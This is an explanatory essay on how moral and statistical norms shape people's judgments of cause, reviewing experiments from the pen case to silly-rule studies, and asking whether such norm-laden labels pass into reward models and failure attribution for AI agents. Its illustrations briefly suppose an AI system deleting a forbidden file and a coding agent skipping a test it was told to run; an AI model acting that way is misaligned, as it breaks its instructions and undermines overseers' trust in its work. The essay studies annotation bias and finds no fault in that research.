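# Do human judgments of cause carry moral norms into learned reward models?

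## Causes, norms and models trained on human judgment

When several things together bring about an outcome, people usually call one of them "the cause", and they tend to pick one that was unusual or broke a rule. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this habit for decades, mostly by asking people what caused the ending of a short written story. The habit now matters to artificial intelligence because developers train and grade AI systems partly on human answers to questions such as "what caused this?" and "which step made it fail?". If those answers depend on rules and expectations as well as on what led to what, the judgments of models trained on them may also depend on rules and expectations.

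The standard example comes from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members should buy their own. Both groups take pens, and the receptionist has repeatedly emailed the faculty reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant meet near the desk, and each takes a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to take an important message, but there are no pens left.

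Participants then considered the sentences "Professor Smith caused the problem" and "The administrative assistant caused the problem". Most said that the professor had caused the problem and that the assistant had not, according to Knobe's *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010). *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, by Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues, cites Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009) and gives the mean ratings as 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

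The early evidence was thin, so later replications deserve more weight. One of the two early pen studies, either Knobe and Fraser's own or a 2009 follow-up by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby, had only 18 participants, as Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) complained in *Two types of typicality*. In *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers gave a slightly rewritten story to 126 people and dropped 55 who failed a comprehension check. Some participants read that faculty could use the pens and assistants could not; the others read the reverse. Mean agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.32 when he was breaking the rule and 3.70 when he was not. That swap changes two things at once, because the assistant breaks the rule whenever the professor does not. But in *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) describe a version in which both groups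 may take pens, and people were still significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem than when he was breaking the rule.

### Structure and selection

Physically, almost nothing separates the two acts. Each person took one pen. If the professor had left his on the desk there would have been no problem, and Clarke and colleagues point out that the same is true of the assistant. Icard and colleagues write this kind of dependence as a small equation. Let $P$ be 1 if the professor takes a pen and 0 if he does not, let $A$ do the same job for the assistant, and let $E$ be 1 if the receptionist ends up with a problem. Then

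$$E = \min(P, A)$$

so $E$ is 1 only when $P$ and $A$ are both 1. Exchanging $P$ and $A$ changes nothing.

That equation describes the *causal structure* of the case, which is how the outcome would change if each factor changed. This structure is *conjunctive* because the outcome needs all the factors. In a *disjunctive* structure, any one factor is enough. For example, a motion detector might go off if at least one person enters the room, and its equation would have a maximum in place of the minimum. Neither equation includes the rule about who may take pens.

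*Causal selection* is the further step of picking one contributing factor as "the cause", or rating it as more of a cause than the others. In the pen case, people favor one factor over the other although the causal structure is symmetrical. The *norm effect* is the change in someone's answer when a factor violates a norm but its physical contribution stays the same.

Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe a case where adding a norm changes which cause people choose. Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out of the brush, Lauren sidesteps into Mark's lane, and the two collide. When asked what caused the accident, people overwhelmingly choose the cat. When the experimenters add a rule against rollerblading on the footpath and change nothing else, people overwhelmingly choose Mark.

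Many philosophers think selection is not part of causation itself. David Lewis, whom Clarke and colleagues quote, called the habits behind it "principles of invidious discrimination" and set them aside. On his view, the oxygen in a house is as much a cause of the fire as the dropped cigarette, even if nobody would mention the oxygen. Hitchcock and Knobe give norms a more central place. Researchers still disagree about whether the norm effect comes from the alternatives people imagine, from an ambiguity in the word "cause", or from a wish to assign blame.

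### Three kinds of norm

"Norm" has several meanings in this literature. A *statistical norm* is what usually happens. Icard and colleagues give the example of Oregon winters, which tend to be cloudy. A sunny one would violate the norm, though nobody would have done anything wrong. A *prescriptive norm* is what ought to happen, by a moral standard or a rule. The police ought to grant criminal defendants certain rights, and an officer who fails to do so violates a prescriptive norm even if most officers fail too.

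*Norms of proper functioning* concern how a part or device should work. Hitchcock and Knobe tested a story about a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, but not if only one does. The black wire belongs on the battery, and the red wire belongs elsewhere in the machine. One day both touch it. Clarke and colleagues report that people tended to agree that the red wire touching the battery caused the short circuit (a mean of 4.9) and to disagree that the black wire touching it did (2.7). These ratings are close to those for the professor and the assistant, even though this story has no person to blame.

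The wires story also avoids a problem with the pen story. Hours pass between the morning and the missing message, and Sytsma and colleagues worry that a reader might reasonably suppose other people took pens in the meantime, which would make it less clear that both acts mattered. In the wires story, the experimenters stated explicitly that the outcome depended on both acts.

Knobe and Fraser designed the pen case to separate statistical norms from prescriptive ones. Faculty and assistants both typically take pens, so the professor's act is statistically ordinary for someone in his position and violates only a prescriptive norm. Real cases rarely separate the norms this clearly. Suppose an AI system deletes a file and a program crashes. The deletion was rare, forbidden, and a departure from how the system should work, so a person who names it as the cause could be responding to any of these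 facts (or to the causal structure, if the deletion alone was enough to crash the program). Icard and colleagues combine statistical and prescriptive norms into a single measure of how "abnormal" an event is, because the two seem to shift causal judgments in the same pattern. Sytsma and colleagues doubt that statistical norms have any such direct effect on judgments about people.

### Reward models and world models

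A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgments to score behaviour. Developers use the scores to train another model, often a chatbot, to produce behaviour that scores higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

People find it hard to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, so the usual method asks them only to compare. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. Developers assume that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

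$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Only the difference between two scores matters: equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scored response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model to minimise

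$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they turned down, and the average runs over all the comparisons in the dataset.

Two reports on the missing pens might be identical except that one names the professor as the cause and the other names the assistant. If three in four raters prefer the report that names the professor, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The formula has no term for the raters' reasons, so the gap would be the same if they had preferred that report because the professor took three pens and the assistant took one.

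A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. In the simplest notation, it estimates $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state of the world given the present state and an action. If there are two pens on a desk and two people each take one, a good world model predicts an empty desk. The departmental rule doesn't affect that prediction, but it does affect the earlier prediction of whether a professor who has just read the receptionist's email will take a pen at all. Norms therefore belong in a world model as facts that help predict what people do, but once the acts are fixed, they should not change the predicted number of pens left.

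Hitchcock and Knobe argue that nobody needs the concept of "the cause" of a particular event to predict or to deliberate rationally. If they are right, a world model could predict well without ever selecting a cause. Most of the data for such models is recordings of what happened, and human verdicts about causes make up a small part of it at most. The risk of carrying moral norms into a model arises when developers add such verdicts and treat them as information about what depends on what.

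### How causal judgments reach training

A *causal attribution* is a person's answer to a question about what or who caused an outcome. When developers use it as training data, it becomes a *causal label*. The simplest way to collect one is to have an annotator read a passage or watch a clip and then answer "did X cause Y?" Developers use the answer either as a training example or as the correct answer when they grade a model.

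Developers also ask people to find faults in the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. These agents often fail, and an annotator may read the log and mark the step that made the task fail, or the responsible agent if several worked together. This is called *failure attribution*. It is part of the older problem of *credit assignment*, which is deciding how much each action in a sequence contributed to the final success or failure. These failures can easily have the same structure as the pen case. Suppose a planning agent writes a vague but permissible instruction, a coding agent skips a test it was told to run, and the program breaks. Either a clear instruction or a completed test would have prevented the failure, but an annotator who can mark only one step has to choose between them.

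Preferences and critiques can almost completely hide a rater's judgment about cause. For example, a user might describe a quarrel with a flatmate and ask whose fault it was, and a rater then picks one of two replies. Or a rater might read an agent's failed attempt and comment on what was wrong with it. The choice or comment may rest on a view about who was to blame, even though nobody has used the word "cause", and a dataset of pairwise choices records only the choice.

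One fair objection to applying the psychologists' results here is that nearly all the evidence comes from people who read about a case and then give an explicit verdict in words. Danks, Rose and Machery (2013) make this point in *Demoralizing causation*, and they deny that such evidence supports conclusions about how people perceive causes or learn about them from experience. This limit matters less for annotation, because annotators also read a description and give a verdict. The resemblance is imperfect, because an annotator often has written guidelines and a log of many pages, while participants in the pen experiment read three short paragraphs.

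### Three questions in one

Whether human judgments of cause carry moral norms into learned models depends on several questions that need different evidence. One is whether the labels depend on norms at all when the causal structure is held fixed. Experiments like the pen case can answer this for short stories. Answering it for working annotators requires examining the labels they produce and the instructions they follow.

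Models might not learn how causal judgments depend on norms if norm-dependent answers are rare in the data or if annotators disagree about the norms. Even if a model shows the norm effect, it may not have come from the labels. Language models are trained on a great deal of ordinary text before they are trained on any labels, and norms presumably also influenced which causes the people who wrote it selected.

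Whether the result is unintended depends on what the developer wanted. Someone building a model to judge blame as people do wants the norms included. Selection also has practical uses. Hitchcock and Knobe think that it picks out the factors most suitable for intervention, and getting the professor to buy his own pens is arguably the sensible remedy. But a developer who needs to know what would have happened if the assistant had not taken a pen should not rely on a label that clears the assistant, because there would have been a pen left.

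## Experiments on where the norm effect appears

The pen story has a person who breaks a rule, a bad outcome, and a question about something that has already happened. The norm effect might depend on any of these, so psychologists have since removed them one at a time. The effect has mostly persisted, though it disappears in some cases that matter for collecting causal labels.

### Harmless outcomes and irrelevant rules

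In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) recruited 2,022 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of 18 versions of a story about Alice and Zoe, who work for the same company and sometimes log in to its central computer. Nobody knows that if both are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. One day both log in at 9 am and the email goes out. Of the participants, 1,283 then answered a single question about who caused this, choosing from Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

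When the story contained no rule, 81.5% chose "both". In another version, the company wants someone free to answer the phones, so only Alice may log in during the mornings and only Zoe during the afternoons. Zoe logs in at 9 am anyway. Of the 92 people who read this version, 74 named Zoe alone and 12% chose "both".

The rule was about phones, and the outcome was an email that nobody would ever read. So the norm effect can appear without a bad outcome, and even when the broken rule has nothing to do with the outcome. Participants could mark more than one cause, but few did when someone had broken a rule. Developers who give annotators the same option may therefore not avoid the norm effect.

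A bad outcome changed people's answers even when nobody had broken a rule. When the double login deleted important customer emails, "both" answers fell to 48.6% and "neither" answers rose from 11.1% to 43.2%. Apparently many people won't say that someone caused harm if that person did nothing wrong, even though the causal structure is the same as in the harmless version. A good outcome (deleting spam that contained viruses) made no difference.

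Reuter and colleagues also varied the timing. When one person logged in half an hour after the other, with no rule and a harmless outcome, about 44% named whoever logged in last and about 40% chose "both". Psychologists call this preference for the latest event a *recency effect*. Breaking the rule mostly outweighed this effect. When Zoe broke the rule and logged in first, 63% named her alone, and 15% named Alice.

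### One person's violation and another person's rating

In the 1870 case of Carter v. Towne, a man had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get it, and the child was injured. The court decided that the seller could not count as the cause because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Their negligence changed the court's judgment of the seller's causal role, although he would have acted the same way if they had been careful.

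*Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) tested whether ordinary people reason this way. The title refers to the pattern in which one agent's norm violation lowers the causal rating of another agent, whose own actions stay the same. In the first experiment, 60 people read about Bill and Sue, who end up with a matching pair of bookends. In every version of the story, Sue buys the left one from an antique store. Bill either buys the right one from a friend or steals it.

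Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each person caused the two of them to have the pair. Bill's mean rating rose from 4.80 to 5.97 when he stole. Sue's fell from 4.40 to 3.37, a standardised difference of $d = 0.57$. (Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

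Participants also thought that having the pair was a worse outcome if Bill had stolen half of it, so Kominsky and colleagues had not kept the outcome neutral. To fix this, they ran a second experiment with 120 new people, adapting the computer story from Reuter and colleagues so that the outcome was plainly good or plainly bad. Suzy, who followed the rules, got a mean rating of 4.12 when Billy was also allowed to use the computer and 2.13 when he wasn't. Her rating dropped even when the double login had deleted dangerous viruses (from 4.27 to 2.90, $d = 0.69$).

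The third experiment used an office motion detector. Suzy is supposed to come in at 9 am, both she and Billy arrive then, and the detector goes off. When the detector needed two people to set it off, Suzy's causal rating was 4.11 if Billy was also supposed to be there and 2.46 if his boss had told him to stay away ($d = 0.90$, with 234 people across the whole experiment). When one person was enough, her ratings barely differed, at 4.62 and 4.53. The superseding effect therefore depended on whether Suzy's arrival would have set off the detector without Billy, which means people were not simply dividing a fixed amount of causation between the two.

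Superseding makes the problem for causal labels worse, because a violation at one step can also change the label on a different step. Suppose the planning agent writes a vague instruction and the coding agent skips a required test. If people judge such cases as they judged Billy and Suzy, they will rate the vague instruction as less of a cause than if the test had been optional. If a developer used those ratings to improve the planning agent, the ratings would depend partly on the rules for the coding agent.

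### Balls and paddles

All of these were written stories about people. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) instead used videos of moving objects and stopped each one before the outcome. In their first experiment, 275 people watched clips of 15 to 18 seconds in which two balls collided near a paddle and a forked tube, and one ball headed toward a goal. Viewers then completed the sentence "____ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by choosing the collision, the paddle's movement (or its failure to move), the shape of the tube, or some other event.

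Before each clip, participants read a rule, for example that the balls are not supposed to collide, or that the paddle is supposed to block the tube. Everyone saw each clip twice, once with a rule against the collision and once with a rule against what the paddle did.

In all three clips, people chose a factor more often when it broke the rule. In one clip, the odds of choosing a factor were about 14 times as high when it broke the rule. In another they were less than 3 times as high, and most people chose the paddle's movement even when the collision broke the rule. A second experiment, with 359 people, added a fourth clip. The odds ratio was about 14 for the two clips in which the paddle stayed still and about 6 for the two in which it moved.

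In the clips with the weaker effect, the paddle moved after the balls had collided, so Henne and colleagues suspected that recency explained the difference. Their third experiment, with 365 people, reversed the order of events in half the clips. The rule multiplied the odds by about 2.5, and being the later event multiplied them by about 1.8. Henne and colleagues also report a significant interaction between the two, but their estimate for it (0.04, standard error 0.16) is indistinguishable from zero, so it is safer to treat the two effects as separate.

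There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Each person gave six or eight answers, and Henne and colleagues replaced their preregistered analysis with one that does not account for these repeated answers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. Participants also saw the same clip under both rules and answered a question about the rule each time, so they could fairly easily guess what the experiment was about. It is also strange to hear that balls are "not supposed to" collide, and Henne and colleagues concede that such a rule could lead people to think of the balls and paddle as agents.

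Their fourth experiment therefore used no rules. Each of 211 people first watched five clips. Some saw the balls collide and the paddle move in every clip, while the others saw neither happen in any clip. Everyone then saw a clip in which the balls collided and the paddle stayed still, so the stillness was unusual for the first group and the collision was unusual for the second. People again tended to choose the unusual factor.

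The experimenters also put smiley faces on the balls for half the participants and told them that people were controlling the balls. These participants thought the collision was more intentional, but they did not clearly differ from the others in which cause they chose. The test for a difference in choices gave $p = 0.09$ and a wide range of plausible values, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

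In *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) also used animations of physical interactions, where, as in the wires story, there was nobody to blame. Participants selected causes in the same patterns that earlier researchers had found with stories about people acting intentionally.

Henne and colleagues asked, "What will cause the ball to reach the goal?", and a rule against collisions changed the answers even though it has no effect on where the ball goes. This matters for world models because the question is in the future tense, so a developer might assume that the answers are predictions that describe only how the objects will move.

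### Children

Researchers have also asked how early the norm effect appears. In *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge*, Samland, Josephs and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments with five-year-olds and adults. *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (Ozdemir and Walker, 2025) summarizes the story they used, a version of the pen case with animals. Bears may take pens and hedgehogs may not, but a bear and a hedgehog each take five of the ten pens. When asked who caused the problem, both children and adults tended to choose the hedgehog. Ozdemir and Walker point out that a child could get this answer by matching a bad event with a bad animal, without thinking about what depended on what.

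Their own experiments used objects and probabilities instead. Children aged 5 to 7 watched toy stars that spun always, sometimes or never, and then saw two stars on a box that played music. For some children the box needed both stars to spin (a conjunctive structure), and for others one was enough (a disjunctive structure). The children then said which star was the reason the box had played, or the reason it hadn't. In the first experiment, 31 of 32 children chose the star that had done what it normally did. In the second, which used different probabilities, 30 of 32 did. The causal structure made no difference.

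The third experiment had the same logic, but the children could see how it worked, as fans pushed balls that knocked another ball toward a goal. When the outcome needed both factors, 43% of children chose the unusual one, which is no better than chance but far above the near-zero rate in the first two experiments. When either factor was enough, 94% chose the normal one.

These percentages are rough because each experiment had only 32 children, and about half saw each structure. The forced choice may also have hidden what the children thought, because more than half first answered "both" and chose one star or fan only when the experimenter pressed them. Still, a prescriptive norm had a clear effect on five-year-olds, while a statistical norm had a weaker effect, if any, on children who were mostly older.

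### Comparing statistical and prescriptive norms

The most tempting comparison for adults is Kominsky and colleagues' fourth experiment, which had the same design as the motion detector experiment but used a game of chance. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and in one version wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than a certain number. The number was either 2, which gave a 35 in 36 chance of rolling higher, or 11, which gave a 1 in 36 chance. After a win, participants rated how much they agreed that "Alex won because of the coin flip".

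The mean rating was 5.19 when the dice roll was easy and 2.88 when it was hard, so an unlikely roll superseded the coin much as Billy's violation superseded Suzy's arrival. The effect size was $d = 1.70$, nearly twice the 0.90 for the motion detector. (The analysis included 107 people, about half of whom read the version in which either the coin or the dice would have been enough. There, the difficulty of the roll made no difference.)

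These results don't establish that statistical norms have the stronger effect. The experiments used different stories and different questions, one asking about "won because of" and the other about "caused". More fundamentally, there is no common scale for comparing a 1-in-36 roll with disobeying an instruction at work. Experimenters can make an event as unlikely as they want, and a milder contrast between the dice rolls would presumably have produced a smaller effect. Henne and colleagues' estimate for statistical norms is large but too imprecise to settle the matter, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from about 6 to more than 300.

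Prescriptive norms affect causal judgments in some settings where statistical norms do not. Engelmann and Kirfel's *Who Caused It?* (2025) criticizes earlier research for using a very narrow set of scenarios, in which two independent causes occur at the same time. The two logins in Reuter and colleagues' story are half an hour apart, but they are still independent, because Zoe would have logged in whatever Alice did. Engelmann and Kirfel studied causal chains, where the first cause helps to bring about the second, and varied both kinds of norm. People tended to select the cause that violated a prescriptive norm, but they did not tend to select the statistically unusual cause.

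They also asked people which cause would be a suitable target for intervention, and the answers correlated only moderately with the causes people selected. This counts against Hitchcock and Knobe's favored view that people select the factors most worth changing.

This result matters because an AI agent's log is mostly a chain. The agent reads a file, writes code that depends on what it read, and runs a test on the code. If the finding holds for such logs, annotators will be more likely to name a step as the cause if it broke an instruction, but not especially likely to do so if it was merely rare. But this is one study, and finding no effect of statistical norms doesn't show that the effect is zero.

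Another limitation is that most of the evidence for statistical norms described here comes from dice, stars, fans and balls. Sytsma and colleagues' doubts were about judgments of people, so these experiments barely address them. The condition in which people supposedly controlled the balls with faces comes closest to doing so. On present evidence, prescriptive norms affect causal selection in a wider range of cases, but statistical norms can have effects at least as large in some cases.

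### Replications and samples

The basic effect has held up well in adults. Schwenkler and Sievers found it with their version of the pen case, and Kominsky and colleagues found it with the computer story, using ratings instead of the choice of names that Reuter and colleagues had used. Ozdemir and Walker also ran all three of their experiments on adults, 179 in total. When the outcome needed both factors, 78%, 67% and 71% of adults chose the unusual one, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 67% result just missed statistical significance. When either factor was enough, most adults chose the normal one, as Ozdemir and Walker had expected from earlier research.

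These percentages temper the more dramatic results. In Reuter and colleagues' story, most people said "both" in the baseline case, but 80% named Zoe alone when a rule was broken. With stars and fans, roughly three adults in ten still chose the ordinary factor. There seems to be no meta-analysis that gives a single number for the size of the norm effect, and the studies would be hard to pool because some measured agreement on a scale and others counted choices.

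Cross-cultural evidence seems to be missing too. Reuter and colleagues excluded everyone whose first language was not English. Ozdemir and Walker tested English speakers in the United States, and the participants in Henne and colleagues' last experiment were all born and living there. These studies don't show whether people elsewhere give a company's login policy the same weight. This matters in practice because AI developers hire annotators in many countries.

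### From short stories to real records

These designs can isolate the effect of the rule. In the experiments with separate groups, participants were randomly assigned to read or watch one version, and the acts were the same in each. If 12% choose "both" in one version and 81.5% in the other, the rule is the only plausible reason. Annotation data can almost never isolate this effect, because in real records the step that broke a rule usually differs from the other steps in many ways.

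The participants also resemble annotators. Many were crowd workers who did a short task for a small payment, which was $0.20 in Kominsky and colleagues' experiments and between $1.50 and $2.75 in Henne and colleagues' first three experiments. Developers have bought many labels on the same marketplace.

The experimental tasks differed from annotating a long log. Participants had far less to read and usually only two serious candidates for the cause, and the experimenters made sure they noticed the norm. Henne and colleagues asked about the rule before each clip and then repeated it, and Kominsky and colleagues excluded people who couldn't say who was supposed to arrive at 9 am. An annotator reading a log of two hundred steps may never notice that step 40 broke an instruction, in which case the violation can't affect the label. Written guidelines that define "cause" might weaken the effect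 further.

On the other hand, the experimenters usually told or showed people how the outcome depended on each factor, whereas an annotator has to work that out from the log. When it is unclear which of several steps mattered, a broken rule is an easy cue to use, so the effect could also be larger in annotation than in the laboratory.

It is therefore hard to guess even whether the effect is larger or smaller in paid annotation than in these experiments. The direct way to measure it, which none of the experiments described here tried, would be to give two groups of annotators the same real logs, tell only one group that a particular step was against the rules, and compare their labels.

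## Experiments on why norms change the answer

Whether a developer can or should remove the norm effect from a set of causal labels depends on what produces it. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed four main explanations. All four predict that people will name the professor as the cause in the pen case, so researchers have had to distinguish them with more unusual stories about a driver hurrying home with cocaine, tools that malfunction, and a man who won't wear a green cap.

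### Four explanations

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks the norm effect is a bias. In his view, "cause" is a purely descriptive word, but a wish to blame someone distorts how people apply it. A reader of the pen story disapproves of the professor for ignoring the emails and wants to blame him for the missed message. That blame makes sense only if he caused the problem, so the reader exaggerates his causal role to justify it.

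The philosopher Justin Sytsma argues that in ordinary speech "the professor caused the problem" means something close to "the professor is responsible for the problem", and that people who say so are using the word "caused" correctly. This view is hard to tell apart from Alicke's, because on both views the rule changes the answer through a moral judgment. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* distinguishes them by which facts should change a causal judgment. If Sytsma is right, only facts that properly bear on responsibility should. If Alicke is right, anything that makes people want to blame someone can, including that person's gender or general character.

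The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann trace the effect to an ambiguous question. "Did Professor Smith cause the problem?" can be about what his act contributed or about whether he should be held accountable. Participants who interpret it as a question about accountability name the professor, though they may know that both pens mattered equally. Unlike Sytsma, Samland and Waldmann think "cause" also has a purely descriptive meaning, which a clearer question should bring out.

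Hitchcock and Knobe explain the effect by proposing that people judge whether something was a cause by imagining that it didn't happen and asking whether the outcome would still have occurred. These imagined alternatives are called *counterfactuals*, and some come to mind more easily than others. When someone breaks a rule, people readily imagine that the person had followed it. So readers imagine the professor not taking a pen and see that there would have been no problem, but they don't bother to imagine the assistant not taking one. Several theorists have turned this idea into equations.

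Jonathan Phillips and Knobe apply the same idea to judgments that aren't about causes. In one of their stories, a ship's captain must throw his cargo overboard to survive a storm. People readily agree that the storm forced him to do it when the cargo is his wife's art collection, but they agree much less when he knows that stowaways are hiding in the cargo. Phillips and Knobe think the stowaways lead people to consider what else the captain could have done.

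The counterfactual explanation accounts for the results with wires, dice and colliding balls more easily than explanations based on responsibility do, because there was nobody to blame. Kirfel and Phillips make this point in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*. Defenders of the responsibility explanations can answer that statistical and prescriptive norms affect judgments through different processes that happen to give similar results. That answer is more complicated, but it could be true.

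### The speeding driver

Alicke's best-known evidence is an experiment from 1992. Participants read about a man who collides with another car while speeding home to hide something from his parents. In one version it is an anniversary present for them, and in the other it is a vial of cocaine. His motive has no obvious bearing on the collision, but people rated him as more of a cause when he was hiding cocaine.

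Sytsma replied that readers may have learned something relevant from the cocaine. When he repeated the study, people also thought the two drivers differed in how well they could drive. Driving ability bears on responsibility for a crash, so Alicke's result fits Sytsma's view too. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* reports that when Sytsma controlled explicitly for what the agent knew and wanted, breaking a norm had only a marginal direct effect on causal judgments.

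Annotators could make the same kind of inference. If a coding agent skips a required test, an annotator may suspect that it was careless elsewhere too. This might be a sensible guess about the causal structure, since an agent that ignores one instruction may well ignore others. The label would then change partly because of what the violation suggests about the rest of the log, but an experiment that only compared labels with and without the rule would count the whole change as an effect of the norm.

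### People and the tools they use

If norms change the answer because people take a question about cause to be about accountability, the effect should disappear when the question can't be read that way. Samland and Waldmann tested this in papers from 2014 and 2016. One of their methods was to ask about the object a person used, such as a chemical or a pen, because nobody holds an object accountable. When someone broke a rule, people rated that person as more of a cause, but they did not rate the object as more of a cause.

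The result could also have another explanation, because the new question asks about a different candidate cause. Kominsky and Phillips argued in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019) that the counterfactual view predicts the same result. The professor shouldn't have taken the pen, but the pen itself worked normally, so people have no special reason to imagine it behaving differently.

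Kominsky and Phillips tested objects that malfunctioned, violating norms for how they should work. Malfunctions affected causal judgments about objects in much the same way that immoral acts affected judgments about people. This is hard to reconcile with Samland and Waldmann's explanation, since a broken tool is no more accountable than a working one. They could reply that people do call a faulty valve "responsible" for a leak, but "responsible" has no moral meaning in that case, so their explanation would lose much of its content.

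Kominsky and Phillips's results also matter for labels on AI agents. They give little reason to expect that annotators who see an agent as software, and feel no urge to blame it, will report only what depended on what. Such annotators may still pick out the step where the agent didn't work as it should.

### Breaking a rule without knowing it

Samland and Waldmann had another argument against the counterfactual view. An act breaks a norm whether or not the person knows about the norm, so they thought the counterfactual view should predict the same effect in both cases. But their participants judged someone who broke a norm unknowingly to be no more of a cause than someone who kept it. This makes sense if people are really judging accountability, because ignorance is often an excuse.

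Kominsky and Phillips answered by asking people directly how relevant it was to consider what the agent could have done differently. People thought it less relevant when the agent didn't know about the norm, and their ratings predicted the differences in causal judgment. Perhaps an act seems abnormal only if we could have expected the person to avoid it.

Kirfel and Phillips then tested the effect of ignorance on a much larger scale. They took 29 effects from 12 earlier studies. Nine were about causation, and the others were about judgments such as whether someone acted freely or was happy. For each effect, they wrote three versions of a story, in which the agent kept the norm, violated it knowingly, or violated it unknowingly. In the unknowing version of the ship story, the captain has no idea that anyone is hiding in the cargo. Each of the 2,780 people in the final sample read one story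 of each kind.

Only 18 of the 29 original effects replicated, including five of the nine on causation. The causal result is less worrying than it looks, because the norm effect replicated in four of the five stories where the outcome needed both factors, including the pen story. Most of the failures were in disjunctive stories, where either factor was enough. Earlier research had found that people see the rule-breaker as *less* of a cause in such stories, but this replicated in only one of four. Kirfel and Phillips had also rewritten some of the stories to include the ignorant agent, so a failure to replicate may reflect the rewriting.

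Across the 18 effects that replicated, the average effect size was $d = 1.25$ when the agent knew about the violation and $d = 0.44$ when the agent didn't. These averages cover every kind of judgment, so they aren't estimates for causation alone. In most cases, people also didn't think the unknowing agents should have known better. Someone who never bothered to read the rules might get less leniency.

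Kirfel and Phillips also found that people were less likely to consider alternatives to an ignorant agent's action. But this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because ignorance also reduces blame. Sytsma has argued that moral judgments determine which alternatives seem relevant, in which case the relevance ratings would be a consequence of blame, not evidence for a competing explanation. Danks and colleagues cite evidence that people attribute causal power even to factors that don't appear in the counterfactuals they come up with on their own, so causal judgment can't consist only of imagining alternatives.

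These results yield a prediction about annotation, whichever explanation is right. Suppose the coding agent skips the required test because the planning agent never passed on the requirement. An annotator who sees this in the log should be less inclined to name the skipped test as the cause than one who assumes the coding agent ignored an instruction, even though the test would have caught the bug in either case.

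### Silly rules

The rule in Reuter and colleagues' computer story was about answering phones, but logging in, which broke the rule, was also one of the two acts that sent the email. Güver and Kneer used violations that contributed nothing to the outcome in five preregistered experiments with 2,688 people, reported in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*.

The first story comes from a real criminal case. Mark is smoking in the crowd at a music festival. Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches colored powder over the crowd, and nobody there realizes that it can burn. The powder touches Mark's cigarette, ignites and injures several people. One group of participants read the story with no rule. A second group read that the festival had banned smoking, which is clearly relevant. A third group read that the festival had banned going topless and that Mark had come in only his underwear.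 The last group read that the organizers wanted everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and that Mark had agreed but then decided against it.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "Mark caused the injuries", and 195 people remained after exclusions. All three of the other groups, including the one that read about the cap, rated Mark as significantly more of a cause than the group that read about no rule did. They also thought he deserved more blame and punishment.

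Güver and Kneer found the same pattern with a different story, in which Mark leaves trash bags outside his apartment building and sparks from a construction crew's saw set them on fire. The relevant rule banned leaving objects near entrances. Another required blue bags, but Mark used grey ones that were otherwise identical. The silly rule required tenants to tie their bags with a sailor's knot, because many sailors lived in the building.

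For both stories, new participants saw the version without a rule and a version with one on the same page, and rated both versions. If people really think that a missing cap makes someone more of a cause, seeing the two versions together shouldn't change their minds.

| Rule that Mark broke | Festival, separate groups | Festival, side by side | Trash bags, separate groups | Trash bags, side by side |
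|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the harm | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

When people saw the versions side by side, the silly rules no longer had a significant effect in either story, and neither did the ban on going topless. The rule about blue bags still had an effect, but a smaller one. In each of these comparisons, more than 70% of people gave Mark the same causal rating with and without the rule. But most people still rated Mark as more of a cause when he had broken a relevant rule.

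The size of the drop is approximate. Güver and Kneer seem to have divided the side-by-side differences by the spread of each person's differences, and the other differences by the spread of the ratings themselves, so the columns aren't on quite the same scale. Seeing two nearly identical stories might also lead people to answer consistently whether or not they have changed their minds. Even so, probably few of them had a considered view about sailor's knots.

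These results are the best evidence for Alicke's view. Sytsma has said that a violation counts only if it is connected to the outcome, and a missing cap is not connected to it. He could loosen this and say that whatever people treat as relevant to responsibility may affect their causal judgments, but then it is hard to explain why most people stopped treating the cap as relevant once they could compare.

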